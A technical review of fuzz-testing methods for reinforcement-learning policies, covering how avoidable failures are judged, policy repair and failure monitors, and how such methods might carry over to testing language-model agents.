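In every task except ACAS Xu, a policy could probably avoid failure by doing almost nothing. A parked car doesn't hit a fence, agents at rest don't collide, and a robot that keeps standing on flat ground doesn't fall. The failures are still mistakes, because the policy turned a safe situation into an accident. But avoiding failure by doing almost nothing doesn't show that any policy could have driven the route or crossed the terrain. Kang and colleagues' oracle requires the car to arrive, so parking doesn't count as a solution,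 and the tester needs a better way to check whether the task was solvable.

A speed limit does not make every start solvable, because aircraft cannot stop. Two planes 2,000 feet apart, each flying straight at the other at 1,100 feet per second, meet in less than a second. Pang and colleagues do not explain how they recognised unsolvable starts, but their later attempt to repair the policy gives better evidence on whether the collisions were avoidable. For the repair, they labelled frames of failing runs by hand with actions that would avoid the collision. They labelled 13,600 frames, or 136 runs of 100 frames, which is about the number of failures MDPFuzz found in a campaign, so they seem to have found a way out of nearly every collision. In three published examples, the repaired policy avoids the collision from the same start.

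It is less clear than it seems that the policy caused the Coop Navi failures. Because of the seed-pool bug in the original code, some runs may have begun with a collision, which no policy could have prevented.

Pang and colleagues also found that neuron activations in failing runs differed clearly from those in normal runs, while activations in runs from randomly mutated starts mostly looked normal. They conclude that MDPFuzz reaches unusual parts of the policy's internal logic. But these differences don't help determine whether the policy was at fault, because a car about to hit a fence receives unusual images whether or not it could have stopped.

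### A second policy from the same start

In their July 2026 comparison, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a separately trained validation policy completed the task from the same start. They chose the validation policies that failed least often from random starts. These policies failed 0% of the time in MountainCar and Bipedal Walker, and 2.5% of the time in CARLA, where the tested policy failed 7.2% of the time.

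A success by the second policy is direct proof that the start was solvable. A failure proves nothing, since the start may be impossible or merely too hard for both policies. The check discards it either way. This lowers the count for every fuzzer, but not equally. Suppose two fuzzers each find 100 failures:

| | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable starts | 10 | 10 |
| Solvable, and the second policy succeeds | 80 | 30 |
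| Solvable, but the second policy fails | 10 | 60 |
| Failures counted | 80 | 30 |

Each fuzzer found 90 genuine failures, but B's score is much lower because its starts were harder. The check therefore lowers a fuzzer's score for finding situations where even a good policy fails, which may be the ones a tester most wants to know about. Kang and colleagues do not report how many failures the check removed for each method, so the size of the effect is unknown.

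The failure rates suggest that, for random starts in CARLA, the check discards roughly 2.5% to 35% of the tested policy's failures. The share is 2.5% if the two policies fail independently, and 35% (2.5 out of every 7.2 failures) if the second policy fails only where the first one does. It could be even higher for a fuzzer that searches for difficult starts.

CARLA's random traffic can also make the check count a weakness that both policies share as a fault of the tested policy. If two equally good policies each fail from a certain start half the time, there is a one in four chance that the tested policy fails and the second succeeds. Running each policy several times from the same start would reduce this error. A tester could also keep a separate list of the starts on which both policies fail, marked as undecided, and try other policies on them later.

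Excluding supposedly invalid starts by hand risks ruling out ones that can be solved. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues kept the initial velocity fixed to avoid "invalid" inputs, such as a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. But in the version used by He and colleagues in 2026, every run starts at rest. The car's weak engine makes such a start hard, but it can be solved.

### Comparing easier and harder versions

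Metamorphic testing needs no second policy. It checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be, even when the correct outputs are unknown. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, applied this to policies by pairing each starting state with a relaxation, or easier version, of it. If the policy does worse from the easier state, it has a bug.

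Suppose a policy hits a parked van. The tester adds a parked lorry farther along the road and runs the policy again. This time it steers around both and reaches its destination. Any route that avoids both vehicles also avoids the van alone, so the policy could have avoided the first collision by repeating the actions from its second run.

A fuzzer could apply this test in either direction, by making a situation harder after a failure to see whether the policy now succeeds, or by removing an obstacle after a success to see whether it now fails. Eniser and colleagues tested policies for three single-agent games, using hand-designed relaxations that made obstacles easier to avoid. They report that the method was effective at finding avoidable failures.

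The method's main limit is that it finds a fault only when the policy fails in one situation but succeeds in a harder version of it. If a policy hits the van and also fails on every harder version, the test can't show whether the crash was avoidable. A second policy could expose this weakness by avoiding the van. But relaxation can identify an avoidable failure in a situation that the second policy cannot handle.

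The supposedly easier version must also be easier in practice, which is hard to ensure outside simple games. In CARLA, removing a moving car may let the car behind it reach a junction sooner. In ACAS Xu, moving another aircraft farther away can put it on a collision course. In Bipedal Walker, flat ground should be easier than a stump, but the leg movements that carry the robot over a stump might make it fall on flat ground, so one can no longer argue that it would have succeeded by repeating its actions.

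Eisenhut and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive such pairs automatically. They note that deciding whether a policy is suboptimal from a given state is as hard as optimal planning, so a test that needs less computation is useful even if it recognises only some bugs. Their method uses simulation relations, which hold when one state can match every move available from another. One group of their tests alters the state being tested to obtain a suitable partner, and the other keeps and compares upper bounds. The method is for classical planning, where the rules of the task are known. A black-box fuzzer doesn't have these rules.

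### A challenger trained on the policy's own runs

In August 2026, He and colleagues presented DELTA, a tool for what they call self-referential differential testing. Like Kang and colleagues, they compare two policies from the same start, but they train the second policy, the challenger, only on recorded runs of the first:

1. Run CureFuzz on the tested policy for two hours and record every state, action, reward and next state.
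2. Train the challenger on this data with offline reinforcement learning, which does not use the simulator.
3. Fuzz for another two hours, running both policies from each mutated start.
4. Report a start as an optimality bug if the challenger earns a higher total reward.

A policy can have an optimality bug even if it completes its task. A MountainCar policy that reaches the top in 130 steps has one if the challenger needs 129, because the default settings count any difference. In CartPole, the challenger can earn more only if the tested policy drops the pole or runs off the track. But the challenger might also fail after lasting longer, so its higher reward does not always prove that the starting state was solvable.

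He and colleagues tried three ways of training the challenger. Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) estimates the future reward of actions and chooses among those similar to the recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates of future reward for actions that are rare in the data.

The challenger can outperform the tested policy it learned from by combining the good start of one run with the good ending of another. However, He and colleagues assume that the tested policy is deterministic, so the data never contain two different actions for the same state. The challenger therefore has to use actions from similar states, and it may sometimes do better only because it copies the policy inexactly.

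Training the challenger on the policy's own runs makes it less reliable for judging whether a start is solvable. It learns little about situations that the policy never reached, so it may fail from the same starts. An independently trained policy is more likely to avoid those failures.

### How DELTA guides its search

DELTA picks a stored start σ for mutation in proportion to its energy:

E(σ) = αD(σ) + βA(σ) + λ(1 − I(σ)).

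D is CureFuzz's curiosity score, averaged over the tested policy's run. A is the regret, exp(R_c − R_t), where R_c and R_t are the total rewards of the challenger and the tested policy. I measures how much the two runs overlap, and the remaining letters are weights. A mutated start enters the pool if its novelty is above the pool's average, the challenger earned more reward than the tested policy, or the overlap is below average. Comparing novelty with an average avoids the drawback of CureFuzz's fixed threshold.

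To calculate the overlap, DELTA turns each state into a short code with random-hyperplane hashing. It draws several random planes through the origin of the state space, and each plane adds one bit to the code. The bit is 1 if the state s is on the side where s · r > 0 and 0 otherwise, where r is a random vector perpendicular to the plane.

With two measurements per state, the planes are lines. Take three of them, with r equal to (1, −1), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 2):

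| State | Three products | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 | 110 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6, 0.75, −0.3 | 110 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −1.5, 0.75, 2.5 | 011 |

The first two states are close together and get the same code. DELTA then collects the distinct codes in each run and calculates the share of the tested policy's codes that also occur in the challenger's run. If the tested policy's run has codes 110, 111, 011 and 001, and the challenger's has 110, 111 and 100, the challenger's run contains two of the tested policy's four codes, so I is 0.5.

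States in the same direction from the origin, such as (1, 0.2) and (10, 2), always get the same code, because every plane passes through the origin. They are an exception to He and colleagues' claim that states far apart are likely to get different codes. In CartPole, the origin is a centred cart with an upright, motionless pole. If all four measurements grow tenfold, a nearly steady pole becomes one that is close to falling, but the code does not change. The overlap can therefore fail to distinguish a safe run from a near-failure.

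The exponential can also make the regret term much larger than the other two terms. A difference of 10 MountainCar steps gives a regret of about 22,000, while the overlap term never exceeds its weight. In Hopper, where the tested policy averages 3,162, the challenger could lead by more than 709 if the policy falls early, and the exponential of 710 is too large for a double-precision number. The code may rescale or cap the rewards, but the printed formula does not.

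### What the challenger found

He and colleagues tested DELTA on five tasks, including Acrobot, in which the policy must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height. They compared it with CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and G-Model, using the same BCQ challenger to detect bugs for all four fuzzers. DELTA found an average of 2,518 optimality bugs per task. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| Task | Mean reward, tested policy | Mean reward, BCQ challenger | Bugs, DELTA | Bugs with a BC challenger | Bugs without novelty | Bugs, best other fuzzer |
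|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 79 | 94 | 72 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,243 | 2,373 | 1,959 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 2,900 | 2,963 | 3,869 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,232 | 1,465 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,251 | 1,252 | 1,150 |

On average across the tasks, DELTA found 50% more bugs than the best other fuzzer. This is unsurprising because only DELTA used the challenger's lead to guide its search.

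The bug counts are a poor measure of how much is wrong with a policy. In Acrobot, the challenger earned slightly less on average than the tested policy, but this task produced the most bugs. Two policies of about equal quality will each win from many starts, often by a step or two. Even a BC challenger, which only tries to imitate the tested policy, beat it from thousands of Acrobot starts. Requiring a larger difference before counting a bug would show how many bugs matter in practice. DELTA has a setting for this, but He and colleagues left it at zero in every experiment.

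Many of the bugs were also alike. When the team grouped the tested policy's runs by similarity, the 3,752 bugs in MountainCar fell into three or four patterns. In Walker2D, the number of patterns ranged from 445 to 1,506, depending on how similar two runs had to be to count as the same pattern.

Removing novelty from the search reduced the number of bugs found in every task, by 11% to 46%. The reduction was clear in MountainCar and Acrobot, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in the other three tasks. Novelty also helped spread out the bugs in CartPole, where they occupied 81 cells of a grid of starting states with novelty and 39 without it.

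This is better evidence for a novelty signal than most of the earlier comparisons, but removing either of the other two terms had a similar effect. In MountainCar, DELTA found 2,373 bugs without novelty, 2,328 without regret and 2,509 without the overlap. The three signals, though quite different, might be equally useful, or removing any term might hurt the search, whatever that term measures.

In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, He and colleagues ran each policy five times per start and reported a bug if the challenger's rewards were significantly higher at the 5% level. DELTA found 88 bugs, compared with 32 for CureFuzz. Some of these may be false alarms, because with five runs each, the test wrongly reports a bug in almost 5% of comparisons between equally good policies. About 1,850 such comparisons would produce 88 bugs by chance, and the paper does not report how many starts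 DELTA tested.

DELTA's first phase also defined failure more broadly than CureFuzz originally did. In the CureFuzz paper, He and colleagues counted a low reward as a failure only if a catastrophic outcome also occurred. In DELTA's 2026 tests, an Acrobot run failed if its total reward fell below −100, meaning the policy took too long to raise the pendulum. This criterion accounts for Acrobot's failure count, which was the largest of the five tasks at an average of 1,184 in two hours.

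These failures provide some of the best evidence on whether failures outside driving were avoidable. After DELTA had finished, the team retrained each tested policy on the runs in which the challenger had done better, then tested it again from the starts where it had originally failed. The retrained policies succeeded from all of these starts in CartPole and MountainCar, 98% in Walker2D, 90% in Acrobot and 74% in Hopper, so at least these shares of the original failures were avoidable. In Hopper, the retrained policy still failed from about 40 starts per campaign, and it is unknown whether those failures were avoidable.

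## Do the failures found help to repair or monitor a policy?

A tester can use the failures a fuzzer finds to train the policy further, or to train a monitor that raises an alarm when a run seems about to fail. Early papers reported good results for both. In the July 2026 comparison, however, only three of six repairs reduced the number of failures found by random testing. The monitor in that comparison was very accurate, but the experiment did not test whether it could give useful warning.

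### The first repairs, in ACAS Xu

In 2022, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the ACAS Xu policy by continuing its training on their hand-labelled frames from failing runs and an equal number of frames from random runs. MDPFuzz then found 29 failures in twelve hours, 79% fewer than the 139 it found before the repair. On 3,000 random starts that had not led to collisions, the average reward was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after. The repair did not harm ordinary performance on average, although the average could hide a few new collisions.

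He and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2024 with the failures CureFuzz had found. CureFuzz then found 55 failures in the repaired policy, which they report as a 73% fall. A 73% fall implies about 204 failures before the repair, but their average for the unrepaired policy was 268, which would make the fall 79%. The remaining failures were of four types, compared with an average of 12 to 17 before the repair, depending on how finely the team divided the state space.

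Both teams retested the policy only with the fuzzer that had supplied the training data, which tends to make a repair look better than it is. A fuzzer's rules for mutating and picking inputs lead it back to similar parts of the input space, so the retest mostly covers the areas where fine-tuning improved the policy. For example, if a policy has two weaknesses and the fuzzer reaches only the first, a repair that removes the first and doubles the second will look completely successful in the retest.

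### Six repairs of a walking robot

Kang and colleagues repaired their Bipedal Walker policy separately with the failures each method found, then retested every repaired policy with all six methods. They did not repair the other two policies, because MountainCar is simple enough for a policy to overfit and CARLA would have needed more than a month of training.

The training data for each repair consisted of 10,000 transitions from failing runs and 90,000 from the policy's original training. A transition is one step of a run, usually recorded as the state, action, reward, next state and whether the run ended. The failure transitions had ten times the sampling weight of the others, so they made up about 53% of the examples drawn in training. MDPFuzz found 8,952 failures and SeqDivFuzz found 85, but each supplied 10,000 transitions, so finding more failures did not provide more training data.

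In ACAS Xu, the hand labels specified what the policy should have done. Here, the failure transitions record only what it did before falling, so the policy has to learn a better action from the rest of its data. This avoids the work of labelling by hand but makes the repair harder.

The table shows how the number of failures found in twelve hours changed after each repair. Each row is a repair, and each column is the method that retested it.

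| Repaired with failures from | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
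| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

The QDFuzz repair was the best when tested only with its own fuzzer, which found 41.5% fewer failures. But random testing, MDPFuzz and SeqDivFuzz all found more failures after this repair than before.

Kang and colleagues attribute the 41.5% to the variety and quality of QDFuzz's failures. The last column makes this doubtful, because repairs with four other methods' failures reduced QDFuzz's count by even more. SeqDivFuzz was the only method whose count fell most after a repair with its own failures, so the policy did not simply learn to avoid the failures of whichever fuzzer trained it. More generally, each fuzzer's count responds differently to changes in the policy, so no single fuzzer's count reliably measures safety.

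CureFuzz's own result of 0% is uninformative, because the fuzzer had probably reached its limit on seeds each time. Repair with its failures made the policy worse under random testing, raising that count from 4,399 to 6,502. Kang and colleagues call this overfitting to the source fuzzer, but CureFuzz's own count shows no improvement to support that explanation. They also suggest that CureFuzz's failures were too abnormal to be good training data, which is more plausible but untested.

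Random testing is the best of the six methods for judging a repair, because no search rule affects which cases it tests. Under random testing, repairs using failures from SeqDivFuzz, MDPFuzz and random testing improved the policy, and those using failures from the other three methods made it worse.

The SeqDivFuzz repair was the only one that lowered every count, by 2.0% to 79.5%. (The paper's text gives the range as 17.5% to 79.5%, but four of the six values in its table are below 17.5%.) Kang and colleagues attribute this to SeqDivFuzz discarding similar tests, which should leave more varied training data. That would be evidence for a novelty signal, even though SeqDivFuzz found the fewest failures. However, they don't report how much the results vary between repeated repairs. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show whether SeqDivFuzz's failures were better for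 repair or the result was due to chance.

The counts before the repairs raise another doubt. In the repair experiment, random testing found 4,399 failures in the unrepaired policy, but it found 8,026 in the main comparison. QDFuzz found 2,418 instead of 7,330. The paper does not explain these differences, which are larger than most of the effects of repair, or report how many tests were run in the repair experiment. If the methods ran fewer tests this time, a change in speed could also account for part of the changes in the table.

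### How many failures did the repairs create?

A repair can cause regression faults, which are failures from starts where the old policy succeeded. Kang and colleagues looked for them on the same 1,000 random starts from which the original policy had failed 16 times (1.6%). After the MDPFuzz repair, the policy failed 13 times (1.3%), only three fewer.

The underlying changes are much larger than these differences. If the reported regression rate is a share of all 1,000 starts, one can calculate how many of the original 16 failures each repair fixed.

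| Repaired with failures from | Failing starts afterwards | New failures | Old failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Every repair fixed most of the old failures and created about as many new ones. Even the largest imbalance, 10 fixed and 20 created, is weak evidence of harm. If fixing and creating failures were equally likely, 30 changes would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

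It is unclear whether the failure data caused this turnover. Many starts may be so close to the border between success and failure that any small change to the policy changes the outcome. Fine-tuning on normal transitions alone would test this, but Kang and colleagues do not report this control.

The results on the 1,000 starts also conflict with the random-testing column. Repairing the policy with the failures from random testing raised its failure rate from 1.6% to 2.6%, yet random testing then found 8.1% fewer failures in twelve hours. The G-Model repair lowered the rate to 1.3%, but random testing then found 27.6% more failures. Both measures use random starts, so they should roughly agree. Chance or a change in the number of tests may explain the conflict, but until someone resolves it, neither measure is firm evidence that a particular repair worked.

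### Repairing with examples of safe behaviour

Besides examples of its failures, a policy may need examples of what to do in dangerous situations. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, provided such examples without hand-labelling. They used their earlier search method to find where Super Mario Bros. policies failed. For the repair, they took level-completing action sequences from the method's genetic algorithm and kept only the steps near the failures.

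They mixed these steps with the policy's own runs, gradually increasing their share from zero to half so that the training data did not change abruptly. After 5,000 further attempts at the level, they tested the policy again and repaired any remaining failures in a second round. For comparison, they trained the original policy for another 15,000 attempts without repair.

In Level 3, the extra training did not make the policy safer. The first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the policy still earned little reward because it kept failing at a point the tests did not cover. The team noticed this from the length of the runs and added examples from around that point. After this second round of repair, the reward rose and test failures stayed rare.

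In Level 4, the first repair fixed most of the known failures but caused so many new ones that the policy became less safe overall. The second round fixed most of these, and only one test still failed, in three of five repetitions. The result supports retesting after every repair and keeping the old failures in the test set.

The comparison with extra training makes this better evidence for repair than the Bipedal Walker experiment. But the repaired policies also had safe examples that the others lacked, so the benefit may have come from having any successful runs to learn from. Repairing a policy with successful steps chosen at random would show whether concentrating on the failures helps.

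### Can a monitor warn of a failure in time?

A monitor watches a policy in use so that a safety mechanism can step in before a failure. *SMARLA* (2023), a paper on such monitors, aims to predict safety violations accurately and as early as possible.

Pang and colleagues built a detector from the policy's neuron activations, so using it requires access to those neurons. They grouped normal and abnormal activations into clusters and flagged a new state if its activations were too far from the normal ones. They used 6,000 examples, half of them from MDPFuzz's failures, and held back a random 20% for testing. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.78 for every policy. At 0.78, the detector ranks a random abnormal example as more suspicious than a random normal one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If frames from the same run were in both the training and the test data,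 even this modest result may be too favourable.

Kang and colleagues' monitor uses only observations and actions, so it also works for a black-box policy. Its set-up is adapted from DRLFailureMonitor, on which Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since built a newer monitor, *FMMDP*. Kang and colleagues took the last 25 steps before the failure from each failing Bipedal Walker run, and 25 consecutive steps from a random point in each successful run. They then used 3,000 of these 25-step windows, 30% of them from failures, to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

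The classifier was right 93% to 100% of the time, even on failures from fuzzers that had not supplied its training data. However, a classifier that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 93.17%, when the classifier was trained on random testing's failures and tested on CureFuzz's. The false-alarm rate in that case was only 0.24%, so almost all the errors were missed failures, and the classifier missed about 22% of failures.

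Monitors built from the failures that CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz found were at least 95% accurate on every fuzzer's failures, while the other three methods' monitors dropped to between 93% and 94%. This slightly favours fuzzers that seek novelty, although their monitors also raised more false alarms, up to 5.16%.

Kang and colleagues conclude that failures from different fuzzers share patterns. But every failure in this task is a fall, and in the last 25 steps the robot may already be toppling. The classifier could score highly just by recognising a fall in progress, when it may be too late to prevent it. The evaluation did not include earlier parts of failing runs, when a warning would be most useful.

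Medical researchers call this problem temporal bias. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Temporal bias in case-control design* by predicting childbirth from insurance records. They trained models on one month of records from three months before each delivery, and on matching records from other patients. The models did well on test data selected in the same way. They did far worse at predicting who would give birth that year from everyone's January records, because many of those women were not yet pregnant in January. Models trained for the January task did better on it, but not as well as the first models had done on the easier test.

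False alarms also add up in continuous use. A full run of 300 steps contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. At a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per window, the 984 successful runs in 1,000 would produce about 28 false alarms, compared with 16 real failures. A monitor that checked at every step would probably raise more false alarms.

A better test would apply the monitor throughout complete runs in which failures occur at their natural rate. It would measure the share of failures the monitor predicts 25, 50 or 100 steps ahead, and the number of false alarms per run.

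## Do these methods work on language-model agents?

Nobody appears to have published a test of MDPFuzz or CureFuzz on a language-model agent. The basic loop of changing the starting state, running the policy and checking the outcome carries over easily, but the density model, the curiosity score and the sensitivity measure would all need changes. Since 2025, researchers have built other fuzzers for agents and their tools, some with their own novelty signals. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced U-Fuzz, the closest of these to the policy fuzzers. U-Fuzz found three to four times as many failures as random mutation, but it is unclear how much of that improvement came from novelty guidance.

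A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web search. A program called the scaffold runs each call and adds the result to a transcript, which the model reads to choose its next call. The model and the scaffold together are the policy. The starting state is the written task plus everything the agent can reach, such as files, web pages or stored memories. For a programming task, the oracle is usually a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

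### What counts as a state?

The simplest choice of state is the whole transcript so far. It contains every earlier state, so the Markov property holds. But the transcript grows at every step, so no state occurs twice in a run, and two runs share a state only if their transcripts match word for word up to that point. Almost every run therefore counts as new under exact comparison.

The density formula also loses its purpose. Each transcript contains the one before it, so the probability of the pair (s_t, s_{t+1}) is simply the probability of s_{t+1}. The product becomes

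p(run) = p(s_0) × p(s_1)/p(s_0) × p(s_2)/p(s_1) × … = p(s_{M−1}).

Everything in the formula cancels except the probability of the final transcript, so a tester would still have to estimate the density of a whole run at once, which MDPFuzz uses the formula to avoid. A tester could train a small language model on the transcripts of earlier runs and use the probability it assigns to a new transcript as the nearest counterpart to MDPFuzz's density. But a low probability could mean unusual wording as easily as unusual behaviour.

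A summary, such as the latest tool call, can recur, but the formula gives wrong answers if the summary leaves out something that affects what happens next. Suppose half of an agent's earlier runs went "read the file, edit it, run the tests", and the other half went "search the web, edit the file, submit". The agent then does something it has never done before: "read the file, edit it, submit". Half of the earlier runs began by reading, an edit always followed, and half of the edits led to submission, so the formula gives the new run 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each of the familiar runs also gets 0.25, so the formula cannot distinguish them from the new run, in which the agent skipped the tests that had always followed reading and editing a file.

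Some agents need only a short state. *LLM4Cov* (2026) describes one that writes test programs for hardware designs. At each step, its model receives the design, the latest test program and the simulator's output, but none of the earlier attempts. These three inputs are the whole state, so the Markov property holds without a growing transcript. The paper compares this agent with a more common kind, which reads its full history.

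Gaussian mixtures also need numbers. An embedding model can supply them by turning a text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With 1,000 numbers per state, a pair of states has 2,000, and the covariance matrix of each Gaussian has about two million distinct entries. MDPFuzz's running averages put 99% of their weight on roughly the last 460 states, or nine runs of 50 steps. A Gaussian fitted to so few points would have almost no width in most directions, so nearly every new state would fall outside it. Compressing the embeddings to ten or twenty numbers would solve this but discard much of the detail.

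### New wording or new behaviour?

CureFuzz's two networks could take embeddings as input without estimating a covariance matrix, but the distance between embeddings may not reflect how much the agent's behavior differs. "I'll open the settings file" and "Let me check how this is configured" may get quite different embeddings even if the agent makes the same tool call after each. "Refund order 1042" and "Refund order 1024" will get nearly identical ones, although one of them may refund the wrong customer. A curiosity score could therefore rank familiar actions described in new words above a new and serious mistake.

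Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can keep phrasing the same decision in new ways. Random network distillation can handle random outcomes, but not states that keep changing. Its novelty score for harmless rephrasing falls only as far as the predictor learns to handle phrasings it wasn't trained on. A tester could measure the problem by running one input many times and comparing the scores of runs with identical tool calls. Any difference between those scores comes from the wording or from what the tools returned.

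Recording tool calls avoids most of this problem. *VeriGrey* (2026), a grey-box method for testing agents' security, wraps each tool in a thin logging layer and uses the sequence of calls to decide which inputs to keep and how many mutations each one receives. That number of mutations is what "energy" originally meant in AFL.

Two long runs will also rarely have the same complete sequence of tool calls, because an agent with five tools can make about 9 × 10³⁴ different sequences of 50 calls. There are only 25 possible pairs of consecutive calls, so a fuzzer might see all of them within a few runs. Sequences of three calls (125 possibilities) or four (625) may be a better compromise. Tool names also don't include the arguments, so a refund to the wrong customer would still look familiar to the fuzzer.

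Another option is to label each test by the kind of fault it targets. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a language model assigns each test of tool-call safety a mechanism (such as accepting outside information without checking it), a position and a scenario. A test counts as new if no baseline test has the same mechanism and position. If one does, a language model judges whether the scenario is new. Rephrasing a test should not change its labels, but if no label fits a new kind of failure, the model may give it the nearest one, making the failure seem familiar.

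### When a run can only pass or fail

Many agent benchmarks give 1 for success and 0 for failure, which disables MDPFuzz's reward condition. MDPFuzz never adds a failing task to the pool, and it doesn't add a successful one under this condition because the task earns the same reward as its parent. The pool could then grow only through a novelty signal. Without one, the unguided fuzzer, which did best in the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, would keep making single changes to its initial tasks without building on earlier ones.

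Partial credit would restore some guidance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, divides a task into checks, worth 28 points in one case. A fuzzer could then distinguish an agent that stalled halfway from one that nearly finished. But someone has to write these checks for every task, and an agent that takes an unexpected but valid route may fail some of them.

A tester could also run each task repeatedly and use the success rate as the reward, but this takes many runs. Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time and a slightly harder version 70% of the time. The tester needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

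### How chance distorts sensitivity

Sensitivity is measured from only two runs, one of which starts from a slightly changed state. If the agent's success is partly random, the two runs can differ even when the change has no effect. For an input with success rate *p*, two independent runs have different results with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Success rate, original input | Success rate, changed input | Chance that two runs differ |
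|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 70% | 34% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |

If an agent succeeds on an input half the time, two runs on that input will give different results half the time. On average, MDPFuzz would assign this input more energy than one where a small change lowers the success rate from 90% to 70%. Each measurement gives a reward difference of either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the input gets no energy and the fuzzer never mutates it.

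The measure would still favour inputs with success rates near 50%. These may be worth testing further because the agent is unreliable on them, but running the same input repeatedly would identify them more directly. Averaging also reduces the noise slowly. With five runs of each version and a success rate of 50%, the two measured rates differ by about 25 percentage points on average, even if the versions are identical.

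The denominator, the size of the change, is also a problem because text has no natural unit for measuring it. Changing order 1042 to 1024 alters two characters but creates a different task, while a paraphrase can alter every word and leave the task the same. A fuzzer that measured size in characters would rate the first kind of change as highly sensitive for a reason unrelated to the agent's reliability.

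*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, using 60,000 runs with three models and two scaffolds. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run of each task was counted. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely next word.

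The overall score averages 500 tasks, so it varies much less than the result of a single task. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the overall score means that two runs of the same task have different results about 22% of the time. A fuzzer works with individual tasks, so it has to deal with this higher level of noise.

Results seem to vary more between runs on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* reports the most variation in complex tasks that involve several applications, and attributes it to early choices whose effects compound. Two of the models tested had the same best score of 0.80, but one could not reproduce it reliably.

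*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Luitz, Takher and colleagues, 2026) makes tests repeatable by replacing the language model with fixed responses. This is useful for finding bugs in the scaffold, but it doesn't help a policy fuzzer, because the model is the main part of the policy under test.

### What a twelve-hour campaign could cover

Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes per run and the tester can run 50 copies in parallel. That gives 150 runs an hour, or 1,800 in twelve hours, which is close to the roughly 1,900 to 2,400 CARLA tests per method in the comparison by Kang and colleagues. But if the tester runs every input five times to reduce the effect of chance, they can test only 360 inputs in twelve hours. Measuring sensitivity with five more runs on a changed version of each input would reduce this to 180.

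Repetition also makes rare failures harder to find. If one input in 1,000 always makes the agent fail, 1,800 different inputs have an 83% chance of including at least one of them, while 360 have a 30% chance. The tester could instead run each input once and repeat only the failures. If a tenth of the inputs fail the first time, and each of these gets four more runs, 1,800 runs cover about 1,290 inputs. This confirms failures with fewer runs but leaves the rewards of successful runs as noisy as before, and the fuzzer relies on those rewards to guide its search.

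Running 50 agents at once limits the search if the fuzzer chooses each batch of 50 together, because it then gets feedback only 36 times in twelve hours. A fuzzer that runs one test at a time can use each result to choose the next test.

The time needed to compute a novelty signal would no longer matter. He and colleagues found that even MDPFuzz's analysis took at most about a second per input, which is negligible next to a 20-minute run. Guidance would displace hardly any tests, so almost any increase in yield would make it worthwhile.

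Money may be a tighter limit than time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. At that average, a campaign of 1,800 runs would cost about $3,300. But costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a single task on SWE-bench Verified cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. At those prices, the same campaign would cost from $144 to $57,600.

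Published costs also need checking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one 50-task evaluation from its records and got $41.76, compared with the published $489.29. The discrepancy came from how the accounts treated cached prompts, which are text the model has already processed and can reuse at a lower price.

Researchers already run agents on this scale. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports about 15,000 runs, each limited to 80 steps and $1.50. *FML-bench* (2026) tests agents that carry out machine-learning research and allows 100 optimisation steps per run. The table compares both papers' totals with the worked budget.

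| Work | Agent runs |
|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 60,000 |
| Kapoor and Stroebl | 21,730 |
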